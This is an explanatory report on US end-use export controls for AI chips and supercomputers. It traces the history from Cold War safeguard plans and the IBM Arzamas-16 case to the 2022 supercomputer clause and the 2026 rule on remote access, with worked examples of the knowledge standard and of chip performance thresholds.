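# US Export Rules That Depend on What AI Chips Are Used For: Supercomputing and Model Training

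## How US export law can restrict a use rather than a product or a buyer

US export controls are the federal rules on which goods, software and technical knowledge people may send abroad, to whom and for what purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover products with both civilian and military uses. These products include AI chips and supercomputers. American companies have sold supercomputers abroad under government conditions since the 1980s.

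Most export rules depend on what the product is, where it is going and who is buying it, all of which a seller can check before shipping. A smaller group depends on what the buyer will do with the product. Since October 2022, BIS has written several such rules for advanced chips. One covers chips meant for supercomputers in China. The newest, from November 2026, covers chips in data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China. One chip can run many kinds of job, and its owner can switch between them by loading different software, so it is unclear whether a seller can find out what a buyer computes, and whether the government can enforce a rule based on that use.

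### Item, end user and end use

Suppose a company in Texas sells 2,000 advanced AI chips to a Norwegian firm that owns data centers and rents out their computing power. BIS could write a rule requiring a license for this sale, meaning official permission before the chips ship, on any of three grounds.

An item control depends on the product and usually on the destination country. BIS's Commerce Control List describes products by their technical features and includes AI chips above a certain performance level. Sending these chips to China requires a license, whether the buyer is a hospital or a weapons laboratory, but sending them to Norway does not.

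An end-user control depends on who receives the product. BIS publishes an Entity List of foreign organizations to which exports need a license, and a seller can search it for the buyer's name. According to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a license is also required if the chips are for a company that has its headquarters in China, or whose ultimate parent (the company at the top of the chain of ownership) does. The sale would therefore need a license if the Norwegian firm were a Chinese subsidiary. If its owners are Norwegian and its name is on no list, the end-user control doesn't cover the sale either.

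An end-use control depends on the activity an item will be used for. If the Texas company knows that the Norwegian firm will rent most of the chips to an AI developer in Beijing, the November 2026 rule requires a license, although neither the country nor the buyer would have triggered one. End-use controls are attractive because they cover transactions that look harmless on paper. They are also harder for sellers to comply with, because a seller can find a chip's specifications in its data sheet but can't look up how someone else will use it later.

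### Exports, transfers and part 744

In the EAR, an "item" can be a physical commodity, software or technology, and a "license" is BIS's authorization for an export, a reexport or some other regulated activity. Exporting means sending an item out of the United States, and reexporting, according to BIS guidance, means sending it from one foreign country to another. The rules still apply to items once they are abroad, and they also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

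The remaining term, transfer (in-country), matters most for rules about use. The same guidance describes it as the passing of an item from one person to another within a single foreign country. The regulation itself, BIS's *Transfer (in-country)* (2016), defines it more broadly as a change in "end use or end user" within the same country. The Norwegian firm would therefore make a transfer if it began using its chips for a different purpose, even if it still owned them and never moved them. That transfer would require a license only if a rule covered the new purpose. But the definition lets BIS regulate chips long after the sale, and whoever holds them by then must apply for any license required.

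Most of the restrictions on use are in part 744 of the EAR. The regulations contain ten general prohibitions, and part 744 gives the details of General Prohibition Five, which covers end uses and end users. The opening sections of part 744 deal with nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons. Lawyers often call such provisions "catch-alls" because they can cover ordinary products. BIS tells exporters that a sale may need a license because of its end use or end user even if it doesn't need one for its destination.

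Section 744.23, which has the long title BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, shows how an end-use clause fits together. In its February 2025 text, the part on supercomputers has four elements:

- the item is one of the chips, computers or components that the clause lists;
- the exporter has "knowledge," at the time of shipment, of where the item is going and what it is for;
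- the activity is developing, producing, operating, installing or maintaining a supercomputer, or making parts for one;
- the supercomputer is in, or bound for, Macau or a country in Country Group D:5.

BIS sorts foreign countries into lettered groups. Group D:5 consists of countries under a US arms embargo. China is in this group, and for export purposes China includes Hong Kong, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). The chip rules usually name Macau separately.

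The clause applies only when all four elements are present. It does not cover a chip for a supercomputer in Norway, or a chip for one in China if the exporter does not know of that destination and use. BIS can also notify a company that shipments to a certain customer need a license because the risk of a forbidden use is unacceptable. An official may give this notice orally, with a written version to follow within two working days. From then on, the company needs a license for those shipments whatever it believes about the customer. A company that has received no notice must still obey the general clause.

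A license requirement stops short of a ban because BIS can approve applications, and BIS sets out how it will judge them. Under section 744.23, it applies a presumption of denial to China and to companies with a Chinese parent, and a presumption of approval to companies based in the United States or certain partner countries, unless Chinese owners hold a majority. It decides some other applications case by case, which allows it to attach conditions.

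### What counts as knowing

Under the EAR, a seller can know what a chip is for without having been told. BIS's definition of knowledge includes both "positive knowledge that the circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur" and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence." Officials can infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or willful avoidance of facts. The same definition covers variants such as "reason to know" and "reason to believe." It sets no numerical threshold for "high probability."

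In its "Know Your Customer" guidance, BIS sets out steps for businesses to follow. The first is to look for red flags, which are signs that a shipment may be headed for an improper use, user or destination. BIS's examples include a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers, a customer who is reluctant to discuss the end use, and a freight forwarder named as the final destination. Some of the newer examples concern computing, such as a customer known to make products for companies involved with supercomputers in China.

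Unless there is a red flag or a specific rule requires more, the exporter has no duty to inquire or to verify what the customer says. If there is a red flag, the exporter must look into it before going ahead. If the exporter finds an innocent explanation, the sale can proceed. If not, the exporter should drop the deal or give BIS the facts, for instance in a license application. An exporter who ships anyway risks being found to have had "knowledge" all along.

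A company cannot avoid liability by arranging not to find out how its products will be used, which BIS calls self-blinding. BIS gives the example of a firm that instructs its sales staff to tell customers not to discuss the end use. Such a policy usually makes matters worse for the firm in an enforcement case. A single employee's knowledge can also count as the firm's knowledge.

In May 2025, after finding schemes to divert advanced chips, BIS added red flags specific to those chips to supplement its general guidance. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* counts 11 new red flags, including an unknown installation address and a customer that will not disclose where its ultimate parent is headquartered.

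Suppose the Texas company never asks the Norwegian firm what the chips are for. If the firm is an established operator, the order suits its business and nothing else looks odd, the general guidance allows the sale. The developer in Beijing may end up using the chips, but the seller had no knowledge of this and has not violated the end-use clause. The result is different if the company had a policy of not asking, or if one of its salespeople had heard who the real customer was and nobody followed up. For advanced chips, not asking has also become harder to defend since November 2026, because BIS now requires chip exporters and data centers to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including who owns or controls them.

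Suppose instead that the seller asks and the Norwegian firm lies, stating in writing that the chips will serve Norwegian banks. According to BIS, a seller may rely on such a statement and repeat it in official documents, unless a red flag obliges it to verify the statement. An order far too large for the banks would probably be a red flag. Without one, the deceived seller is not liable, even though the forbidden use goes ahead.

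A firm that lies about how it will use chips can violate the EAR, which prohibit misrepresenting material facts in license applications and export documents. If it then uses the chips for a forbidden purpose, it may also be making an unlicensed transfer. But this firm is in Norway, where US investigators have less power than they do in Texas.

If the seller discovers the truth a year later, the original sale does not become a violation, because the test is what the seller knew at the time of shipment. But the EAR also forbid acting with knowledge of a violation, and BIS warns that this can cover later requests to service, install or upgrade the equipment.

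The knowledge test makes end-use rules tolerable for businesses because sellers do not have to guarantee what their customers will compute. It also means that a forbidden use does not by itself prove that the seller did anything wrong. An investigator has to show both how the chips were used and what the seller knew when the chips shipped.

### Training, inference and the power of a chip

The uses that matter in the chip rules are kinds of computing. An AI model is essentially a very large collection of numbers. Training sets those numbers. The computer runs data through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired result, works backward to find how each number contributed to the error, and adjusts all the numbers slightly. It repeats this many times. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a user's question, and does not change the numbers.

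Training a leading model can occupy thousands of closely connected chips for weeks or months, while inference divides more easily into separate requests. But both consist largely of multiplying numbers and adding up the results, and the same chip can do either. A rule that allows one and restricts the other therefore distinguishes between two uses of the same chip.

Engineers rate such machines by how many arithmetic operations they perform per second. A petaflop per second, usually shortened to a petaflop, is a thousand trillion operations on decimal numbers per second. The figure means little without the precision, which is the number of bits (ones and zeros) used to store each number. A 64-bit number holds about 16 significant digits, a 32-bit number about seven, a 16-bit number about three, and an 8-bit number only one or two.

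Simulations of the weather or of a nuclear explosion often need 64-bit numbers, because small rounding errors build up over millions of steps. AI models can work with much less precise arithmetic. Developers commonly train them with 16-bit numbers, keeping 32 bits for some sensitive steps, and use 8 bits or fewer for much inference and some training. Lower precision is faster. A chip that handles 16-bit numbers can often do twice as many operations per second with 8-bit ones.

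A limit on raw speed would depend on which precision the manufacturer chose to quote. The EAR avoid this by using total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. A chip's TPP is the highest result across the precisions it supports.

Nvidia's H200, a data-center chip, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

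990 × 16 = 15,840

With 8-bit numbers it is twice as fast, at about 1,980 trillion operations, and since the numbers are half as long the product is again 15,840. With 64-bit numbers it manages only about 67 trillion operations, which gives 4,288. The TPP of an H200 is thus a little under 16,000. (Nvidia's advertised speeds are about double these, because they assume a shortcut that skips over zeros. TPP leaves the shortcut out.)

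If the 2,000 chips in the Norwegian sale are H200s, their combined TPP is nearly 32 million, well over the 12 million at which the November 2026 rule begins to apply. Anyone can calculate this total from the data sheet, because TPP is a property of the item and measures what a chip could do at full speed, whatever it is used for. Two data centers with the same total could be doing different work, one training a model and the other recommending videos.

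### Why renting out a chip was not exporting it

Few AI developers need to own their chips, since they can rent computing power from a cloud provider, a company that runs data centers and sells access over the internet. For years this arrangement fell largely outside the EAR because of BIS's January 2009 answer to a company's letter.

The company had asked about cloud computing and a related method, grid computing, in which customers run programs on a loose group of scattered machines. BIS (2009) replied that providing computing capacity is a service and is not subject to the EAR, since the provider does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. The provider is also not the exporter of the customer's results. However, if the provider sent the customer controlled software or technical instructions, that transfer could be an export.

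The provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. BIS kept one significant exception, section 744.6 of the EAR, which restricts what US persons may do to help with certain weapons even if no controlled item is involved. An American provider needed a license if it knew, under the usual definition of knowledge, that its service would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. So even in 2009 the law could restrict the use of rented computers, but only for a few kinds of weapons and only if the provider knew about that use.

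The company had told BIS that a cloud provider cannot see which application a customer runs, and BIS said that it had relied on the company's account. That account also shaped BIS's answer about computers exported under a license exception that barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using them, even remotely. In a cloud, a customer's job may run on any of many machines, and the company argued that nobody could tell whether a given user had reached a restricted one. BIS agreed that the restriction was impractical in those conditions and said that it did not apply where individual access could not be distinguished.

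Five years later, in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), BIS applied the same reasoning to programs that customers use on a provider's server without downloading them. The foreign user sends data to the server and receives processed data back, so no software leaves the country, although some technology might. BIS applied this reasoning even to certain encryption software that a foreign government agency would have needed a license to download.

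The two opinions are consistent with the EAR, which regulate the movement of items and changes in their use or user. This left a large gap for AI chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that before November 2026, US export controls did not bar a data center from giving remote access to customers in places where shipping the same chips would have required a license. The developer in Beijing could therefore rent H200s in Norway that it could not buy without permission.

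There was some dispute about how wide the gap was. The November 2026 rule contains assertions about the legal status of earlier data centers that served Chinese companies remotely, and Morrison Foerster calls them contestable.

A rule about what renters do must therefore apply to something other than the rental, and BIS applied it to the chips. The November 2026 rule requires a license to deliver chips to a data center when the exporter knows that the center will supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. If the center takes on such customers only later, the change of use counts as a transfer, and the center's owner or operator must apply for the license. Wiley Rein reads this as narrowing, but not entirely overturning, the position BIS took in 2009. The exporter in Texas now also has to know something about its customer's customers.

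## Supercomputer sales with conditions on use, from the 1980s to 2015

American companies sold some supercomputers abroad in the 1980s under conditions that limited what buyers could compute. The buyer agreed to what officials called a security safeguard plan, which required it to run only approved work and let others check. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study that the Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned, describes the usual measures, which included 24-hour surveillance, special software for auditing the computer's activity records, and limits on who could use the machine.

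Such conditions were practical because supercomputers were few and expensive. A basic model from Cray Research, the leading American maker, cost about $10 million, and Cray's main foreign rivals were Japanese. Under an arrangement that began in 1984, the American and Japanese governments coordinated exports of the ten or so fastest models, so a buyer could not easily avoid American conditions by ordering from Japan. At first the Commerce Department worked out the safeguards informally with the manufacturers for each sale, without published rules.

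### A weather computer for India

India wanted a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. American officials worried that India, which had set off a nuclear device in 1974, might use it for weapons work or let the Soviet Union gain access to the technology. In December 1986, after a year of deadlock, the two governments reached a tentative agreement on safeguards, The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*. They kept the terms secret, but the US had reportedly dropped its demands that Americans operate the computer and be free to make surprise inspections. India regarded both demands as infringements of its sovereignty.

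The governments signed in October 1987, but Washington would release only the one-processor Cray XMP-14, not the two-processor XMP-24 that India had wanted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. The sale was worth $20 million. An Indian minister told the Rajya Sabha (1987), the upper house of India's parliament, that the two models had identical processors and differed only in capacity. The US therefore relied on a smaller machine as well as on limits to its use. India's National Centre for Medium Range Weather Forecasting received the computer and dedicated it on March 25, 1989.

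India had said it wanted the computer for monsoon and agricultural research. According to *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996), the US ruled out space and nuclear research and kept the computer under direct American security until 1994. If the 1986 report was right, Indian staff may have run the forecasts while Americans controlled access to the machine. It is unclear from these accounts who issued the passwords and who read the logs.

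There is some evidence that the restrictions were enforced. Auerbach (1993), in *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears*, describes a Times of India report that scientists wanted the weather computer for urgent calculations on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles but could not get access. Cray cited the episode to defend a second sale to India, so it had an interest in the story. Because the scientists asked openly, their failure suggests that somebody was controlling access, but it doesn't show whether anyone would have noticed a weapons calculation that an authorized user submitted under a harmless name.

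Weather forecasting was probably easy to supervise. A forecasting center runs much the same model on new data every day, so an unfamiliar program should stand out. But a supercomputer could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, according to The Christian Science Monitor, which left plenty of time for other work.

### What a standard plan required

The terms of later plans are public in BIS's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*, which contains the standard text from the mid-2000s for buyers in higher-risk countries, a group that had included India, China and Russia. Most commercial buyers only had to certify how they would use the computer, but the plan for others was much more detailed.

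The buyer promised to use the computer only for activities that BIS had approved. The plan ruled out work on nuclear explosives, rockets and unmanned aircraft able to deliver weapons of mass destruction, and chemical or biological weapons plants. It also ruled out work on certain nuclear facilities in countries outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The buyer could not transfer the computer or make it faster without BIS's permission.

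The computer had to be kept in a secure building with round-the-clock monitoring. Security personnel decided who could use it, supervised new accounts and changed passwords at unpredictable intervals. They also had to inspect programs "as necessary" and remove any that broke the license conditions. The plan did not require the security personnel to be American or to work for the manufacturer.

The machine's software had to generate usage logs, and the buyer had to keep them for at least two years. (In the 1990s, the EAR had let officials choose from up to 36 conditions, including daily inspection of the logs and a quarterly audit by an independent consultant.) The buyer also agreed to short-notice inspections, in which US officials could analyze any program on the computer, compare the logs with the permitted uses and check the list of users.

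Remote use needed separate permission if it involved what BIS called "computational access," the ability to create, load or execute a program. Only retrieving stored data, or entering transactions into an approved banking program, did not count. Nationals of Cuba, Iran, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria needed US authorization for any computational access, although a commercial buyer only had to keep them from programming the machine.

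These terms are far more specific than a promise of peaceful use, and they give an inspector something to examine. But a log usually records who ran which program, when and for how long, and the same simulation methods can serve civilian and military research. To tell them apart, an inspector may have to read the program and its input data, and understand the science well enough to recognize a false description. The EAR still require a safeguard plan for some computer exports, according to the August 2026 text on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces trade regulations.

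### Sales that failed over safeguards

Officials could refuse a license if they thought nobody would be able to supervise the machine. In one Israeli case, the buyer was a classified site that Americans could not enter. A government committee on nuclear exports voted against the sale, and a Cray official said the computer would go into "a black hole." Then the US raised the speed at which it classed a computer as a supercomputer. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site*, machines below the new threshold no longer needed a security plan, so officials could approve the sale even though Americans still could not enter the site.

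A longer dispute ended the sale of a second Cray to India. Cray built the $10 million machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, but the first Bush administration spent two years disputing how to keep it from being used for nuclear and missile work. India withdrew in December 1992. By then it had spent $10 million on its own computer, the Param, which linked up to 256 small, readily available computers and which India could use for nuclear research without anyone's permission.

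Cray's director of international trade affairs, Lisa Kjaer, complained that the US government had created a competitor. Gary Milhollin, director of the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a Washington think tank, told Auerbach that the outcome proved the policy right, because a country's ability to build a weaker machine is no reason to sell it a stronger one. That argument applies better to the best Crays of the time than to the one India had ordered. Auerbach puts the latest Param at 28 times the power of that machine, although many programs could not make full use of the Param's many linked processors.

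### IBM, Silicon Graphics and the Russian laboratories

In January 1996 the US relaxed its controls and left more of the checking to sellers. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, describes the new rules, which rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). For a group of countries that included Russia, China and India, a company could sell a civilian buyer a computer of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a license. But it needed a license from 2,000 MTOPS upward if the buyer raised military or weapons-proliferation concerns, and the company had to determine whether the buyer did. The Commerce Department approved 395 export licenses for high-performance computers in fiscal year 1995 and 42 in fiscal year 1997.

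Some government and industry officials thought that companies lacked the information to tell civilian buyers from military ones, particularly in China. But in Russia, IBM's Moscow subsidiary knew that its customer, Arzamas-16, was responsible for research on nuclear explosives, according to a Justice Department statement that the USIS Washington File reprinted in *IBM Unit Fined $8.5 Million for Computer Exports to Russia* (1998).

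In February 1996 IBM applied for a license to sell the laboratory one computer. IBM planned to ship it from Germany, which refused permission in May. At about that time the subsidiary opened separate talks with Ofort, a Russian affiliate of the laboratory's purchasing agent, about a network of linked computers, and arranged for laboratory employees to see one at a Japanese government facility. In September it sold Ofort 16 computers and related equipment for about $1.5 million, knowing where they would end up, and a truck took them from the Netherlands to Arzamas-16 in early October. Later that month Commerce told IBM that it would not grant the original application for the time being. In November one of the subsidiary's employees helped install the 16 machines. Ofort ordered a 17th that month, worth about $600,000 with its equipment, although nobody had applied for a license for any of them.

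The subsidiary pleaded guilty in July 1998. It received the maximum criminal fine of $8.5 million and a civil penalty of $171,000, together about four times the value of the sales. Commerce also imposed a two-year ban on its exports but suspended it.

In 1996, the American computer maker Silicon Graphics exported four systems to Chelyabinsk-70, another Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. It pleaded guilty on January 6, 2003, according to the Commerce Department's *Don't Let This Happen to You!!!* (2003). The company agreed to pay $1 million in criminal fines and $182,000 in civil penalties, and BIS suspended a three-year ban on its exports to Russia. The civil penalty also covered illegal exports to Israel and a failure to report exports to three other countries. A Dallas company, Jet Info Systems International, paid $40,000 to settle BIS's allegations that it had sent computers from Germany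 to Arzamas-16 without authorization.

IBM's subsidiary admitted having reason to believe that its machines would be used for nuclear weapons work, which the buyer's identity made hard to deny, so prosecutors did not have to establish what the machines had calculated. Although the legal question was how the machines would be used, the evidence was mostly about who the customer was and what the seller knew.

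The US might never have known of the sales if an official of Russia's atomic energy ministry had not boasted to reporters in January 1997, according to an article from the American Institute of Physics. *IBM Unit Admits It Made Illegal Sales* (Miller, 1998) reported that the Moscow subsidiary had told IBM's headquarters the computers were for oil field research. Russia declined to return the computers. Under a later agreement with the US Energy Department, it moved 16 of them to a civilian computing center, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. HPCs to Be Moved to Russian Civilian Center*.

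### Visits to every fast computer

Congress partly reversed the 1996 policy in the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998. Exporters now had to notify Commerce before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to the group of countries that included Russia, China and India. The government then had ten days to object. Commerce also had to carry out a post-shipment verification, usually a visit by US officials, for every such computer shipped there. The department issued its regulations on February 3, 1998. The threshold of two billion operations per second was high for the time. One Nvidia H200 is more than 30,000 times as fast, by a rough comparison using 64-bit arithmetic.

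GAO found that these visits, as officials traditionally conducted them, confirmed where a computer was but not how it was used. Scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories told the auditors that a computer's use is easy to hide. They doubted that the visiting officials could detect hidden uses, partly because those officials had no computer-specific training. Experts could determine how a computer was used by analyzing the data inside it, but this would be expensive and intrusive.

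The government had also stopped using the stronger powers in its safeguard plans. Commerce officials told GAO that they no longer reviewed computer logs, though they might have in the past. They had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring, and they considered the exporter ultimately responsible for monitoring the plans.

China had long refused visits. In June 1998 it agreed to allow some, but insisted that one of its own ministries conduct them and that they take place within six months of a computer's arrival. It could also turn down any request. American exporters gave notice of 434 computer exports to China in the first nine months of that year. By mid-November, Commerce had completed one visit under the agreement.

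### The 2004 review

GAO returned to the subject in *Export Controls* (2004), which covered visits for all kinds of goods under the EAR in fiscal years 2000 to 2002. GAO staff read the records of 428 checks in eight countries and sent a survey to 35 of the agents who made such visits, and 26 replied. They also accompanied a team in Russia and questioned 25 companies in China, Hong Kong, India and Russia.

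| What GAO examined | Result |
|---|---|
| Licenses for 14 "countries of concern" | 7,680, of which 99 percent had conditions |
| Completed checks | 428, or about 6 percent of that number |
| Checks with a favorable rating | 82 percent |
| Favorable ratings although no agent saw the item | 62 |
| Visits to the importer instead of the user | 104, of which 57 had a favorable rating |
| Companies reporting no question or check about conditions | 9 of 25 |
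| Companies with a copy of the conditions | 5 of 25 |

A favorable rating was supposed to mean that the item was at the right address and was being used as stated. In dozens of cases the agents had no direct evidence of either. The company figures come from a small group, but they suggest a simpler problem than technical skill, which is that users who have never seen the conditions may break them without knowing.

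About two-thirds of the agents said conditions on digital computers were easy to check. About three-quarters gave a less confident answer for information systems, including software. Agents can see a computer and read its serial number, but evidence of a forbidden calculation would be in the software and data.

GAO found one case in which officials had verified use properly. In February 2003, engineers from the Commerce and Defense Departments spent a day learning about semiconductor manufacturing tools, then examined the equipment in China and concluded that the company had complied. A license for such tools might limit how fine the circuits they make can be, and the finished chips provide physical evidence. A calculation may leave no such evidence, because the user can delete the program and its results before inspectors arrive.

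The Commerce Department accepted GAO's recommendations to improve technical training, check license conditions during visits, and notify users of the conditions in writing. It rejected the conclusion that visits gave only limited assurance, and argued that GAO expected too much of them. It wrote that a check verifies an item's location and use "at one point in time" and cannot rule out later misuse. Commerce had other ways to catch violations, including industry tips and prosecutions. GAO answered that the department, in its own guidance, had called the visits the first line of defense after export. Commerce officials told GAO that no closed enforcement case had begun with a visit, although their database did not record how investigations started.

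Commerce's reply largely concedes the point about computers, since an owner can load different software once the inspectors leave.

### Intel and Tianhe-2

In 2015 the US government refused sales instead of supervising how the computers were used. It denied Intel a license to supply processors for an upgrade of Tianhe-2, a Chinese supercomputer, and it put China's National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List over supercomputers linked to nuclear weapons work. A safeguard plan of the older kind would have been harder to run, because a company that sells processors has less reason than Cray had to keep its own staff near the finished machine. The listing meant that exporters did not have to judge what the university would compute, but they still had to watch for intermediaries such as Ofort, which had ordered IBM's computers in its own name.

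## The October 2022 clause on supercomputers in China

The 2015 Entity List additions covered one supercomputer builder and three centers that housed its machines. Other Chinese builders could still buy American processors if they were not listed. On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) released a rule that defines the supercomputers it covers instead of naming their owners. Since October 21 of that year, section 744.23 of the EAR has required a license for many chips and computer parts if the seller knows they are meant for a supercomputer in China.

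BIS justified the clause by writing that China was using supercomputers to improve calculations for designing and testing weapons, including nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It said China was also using advanced computing for military planning, signals intelligence and the surveillance of its own citizens. The clause applies whether or not a particular supercomputer is used for these purposes, so a Chinese weather service that wants processors for a new one is in the same position as a weapons laboratory. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), in a rule that answered 43 public comments on the 2022 controls, explained that China's policy of fusing civilian and military development had made it much harder to identify sales that would serve only civil purposes.

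The restricted "use" is building or running a machine of a certain size, whatever it calculates. Nobody has to check the machine's programs or logs, which inspectors could read under the old safeguard plans. The difficulty for the seller is knowing how large the buyer's machine is or will be.

### The items and activities covered

BIS gives each type of controlled product a category number, and the clause lists the categories of chips, computers and computer parts that it covers. Several of these categories cover everyday goods, such as 3A991, which includes many general-purpose chips, and 5A992, which includes mass-market products with encryption. A company can normally ship these goods to a Chinese car maker without a license, but it needs one if it knows that the car maker will put the chips into a supercomputer.

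The list leaves out 3A090 and 4A090, the categories that BIS created in the same rule for the most powerful AI chips and the computers containing them. Those already need a license for China, whatever the buyer uses them for. The clause therefore matters most for weaker chips and for the ordinary processors that surround the powerful ones. It applies no matter who made the rest of the machine, so an American processor for a supercomputer built mostly from Chinese chips still needs a license.

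The clause covers the development, production, installation, operation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing of a supercomputer, so it applies to a replacement processor for a machine that has run for years as well as to parts for a new one. The EAR has a license exception for replacement parts for lawfully exported equipment, but BIS allowed no exceptions for supercomputers. A commenter asked for an exception for goods shipped before October 7, 2022. BIS refused because existing machines depend on a supply of parts, and it no longer wanted American parts to keep them running.

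Repairs inside China can also require a license. In answer to another comment, BIS said that handing an item to a repair company is a transfer (in-country), because the company uses it for a different purpose than the owner does. The usual exceptions do not apply to part 744's end-use rules. By this reasoning, the operator of a Chinese supercomputer would need a license to send a covered circuit board to a local workshop. If a technician repaired the machine on site and the operator kept control of it, there would be no transfer, but any new covered parts would still need a license.

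The second half of the clause covers parts that reach the supercomputer inside another product. For example, if a chip maker sells processors to a Chinese server manufacturer and knows they will be built into servers for a supercomputing center, it needs a license for the processors, even though it has no dealings with the center. BIS adjusted the wording in 2023 to make clear that the clause applies to such indirect sales.

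Commenters asked how far the clause reaches. One complained that the rule could block a standard laptop if somebody "used" it in a supercomputer. BIS replied that it had clearly defined the machines of concern, but this did not settle whether the rule could block the laptop. Another asked about networking equipment for the offices of a company that makes supercomputers. BIS agreed that such equipment falls outside the clause if it plays no part in the listed activities, but told exporters to check how the office network relates to those activities. It also confirmed that merely reselling a supercomputer is not a listed activity, although a reseller who knows of a violation can still be liable.

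BIS contradicted itself on data storage. A commenter asked it to confirm that a free-standing storage unit, with its own drives and controller, is not a "component" of a supercomputer. BIS replied in one sentence that such a unit is not a component of a computer and in the next that it counts as a "component" for this clause, so a cautious seller would apply for a license.

### How many chips make a supercomputer

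BIS defines a supercomputer as a computing system with a "collective maximum theoretical compute capacity" of at least 100 petaflops with 64-bit numbers, or at least 200 petaflops with 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet or less. Because the capacity is theoretical, the machine's actual speed and idle time don't matter.

The volume looks arbitrary until one reads the first note to the definition, which bases it on a rack measuring 4 by 4 by 6.5 feet:

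4 × 4 × 6.5 = 104 cubic feet

41,600 ÷ 104 = 400 racks

Those racks would be spread over 6,400 square feet, a square with sides of 80 feet. A standard equipment rack is about 2 feet wide, so 400 of them would leave roughly half the floor free for aisles. Under the note, the space can include empty floor between racks, and neighboring stories if the system occupies more than one.

In 2022 these limits were high for a scientific machine. Two Chinese computers on the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers, had theoretical speeds above 100 petaflops at 64 bits: Sunway TaihuLight, at about 125, and the upgraded Tianhe-2, at just over 100. China had, however, stopped submitting its newest machines. BIS expected only five extra license applications a year from the supercomputer clause, compared with 1,600 from the new controls on advanced chips. The low figure suggests BIS had a small number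 of machines in mind, though it may partly reflect the poor odds of getting a license.

AI clusters reach the limits much more easily. The table shows how many chips it would take, based on the speeds in Nvidia's data sheets, in teraflops (thousandths of a petaflop). The last column is based on the smaller of the two counts and on racks that each hold four eight-chip servers, a common arrangement.

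| Chip | 64-bit speed | Chips for 100 petaflops | 32-bit speed | Chips for 200 petaflops | Racks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 19.5 | 5,130 | 19.5 | 10,260 | 160 |
| H100 | 67 | 1,490 | 67 | 2,990 | 47 |
| H20 | 1 | 100,000 | 44 | 4,550 | 142 |
| B300 | 1.25 | 80,000 | 75 | 2,670 | 83 |

All four fit easily within 400 racks. At this spacing the full volume would hold 12,800 chips, and if they were H100s they would reach about 860 petaflops at 64 bits, more than eight times the limit. So the volume rarely keeps a modern AI cluster from counting as a supercomputer, and whether it counts usually depends on how many chips it has.

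(The 64-bit figures for the A100 and H100 include their specialized matrix circuits, since the definition asks for the maximum. The 32-bit figures exclude a format called TF32, which Nvidia's matrix circuits handle much faster. Despite its name, TF32 keeps only about three significant digits, so it is not single precision in the usual sense. If BIS counted it, about 400 H100s would be enough.)

The A100 and H100 suit both science and AI. Nvidia made the H20 for the Chinese market to fit within US chip limits, and it designed the B300 mainly for AI. Both of these newer chips have very little 64-bit capacity, which AI hardly needs. Under the 64-bit test alone, a company could link tens of thousands of B300s without the cluster counting as a supercomputer. Such a cluster does count under the 32-bit test, but only because the chips still have a fair amount of 32-bit hardware.

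As a result, the definition can cover one cluster and exclude another that has more capacity for AI training. A cluster of 1,500 H100s exceeds the 64-bit limit, so it counts as a supercomputer. A cluster of 2,600 B300s does not count, because it reaches only about 195 petaflops at 32 bits and 3 at 64 bits. With the 16-bit numbers common in AI training, however, the B300 cluster has nearly four times the capacity of the H100 cluster. A manufacturer that cut 32-bit speed as sharply as Nvidia has cut 64-bit speed could sell chips for much larger AI clusters that would stay outside the definition.

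BIS's control on chips does not have this weakness, because TPP takes low-precision arithmetic into account. The supercomputer definition probably began as a description of scientific machines and now happens to cover many AI clusters because of their size. The choice of chip hardly matters for an AI developer that wants tens of thousands of chips, because 10,000 of any chip in the table would meet the definition, with the A100 qualifying on its 64-bit speed. It matters for clusters of a few thousand chips, where two clusters with the same AI capacity can fall inside or outside the definition depending on the chip used.

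### Clusters that are hard to classify

Suppose a Chinese company puts 5,000 H20s in two buildings on one site, half in each. Together the chips reach 220 petaflops at 32 bits, and each half reaches 110. The racks would fill only about 16,000 cubic feet, but a box enclosing both buildings and the yard between them could easily exceed 41,600 cubic feet. The note to the definition mentions empty space between racks and between adjacent floors, but it doesn't mention separate buildings.

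BIS came close to addressing this question when a commenter asked what it meant by "closely coupled" computing cores, a phrase in the second note. It answered that supercomputers typically have thousands of cores working in parallel "in the same location," joined by a fast connection such as InfiniBand or Ethernet. Computers linked over long distances through the internet would not count. Two halls joined by a few hundred yards of optical cable fall between these descriptions. A company selling chips for one hall would know the address and the quantity, but might not know about the other hall. The network supplier would be more likely to know about both, because it would have to know which machines the cables would connect.

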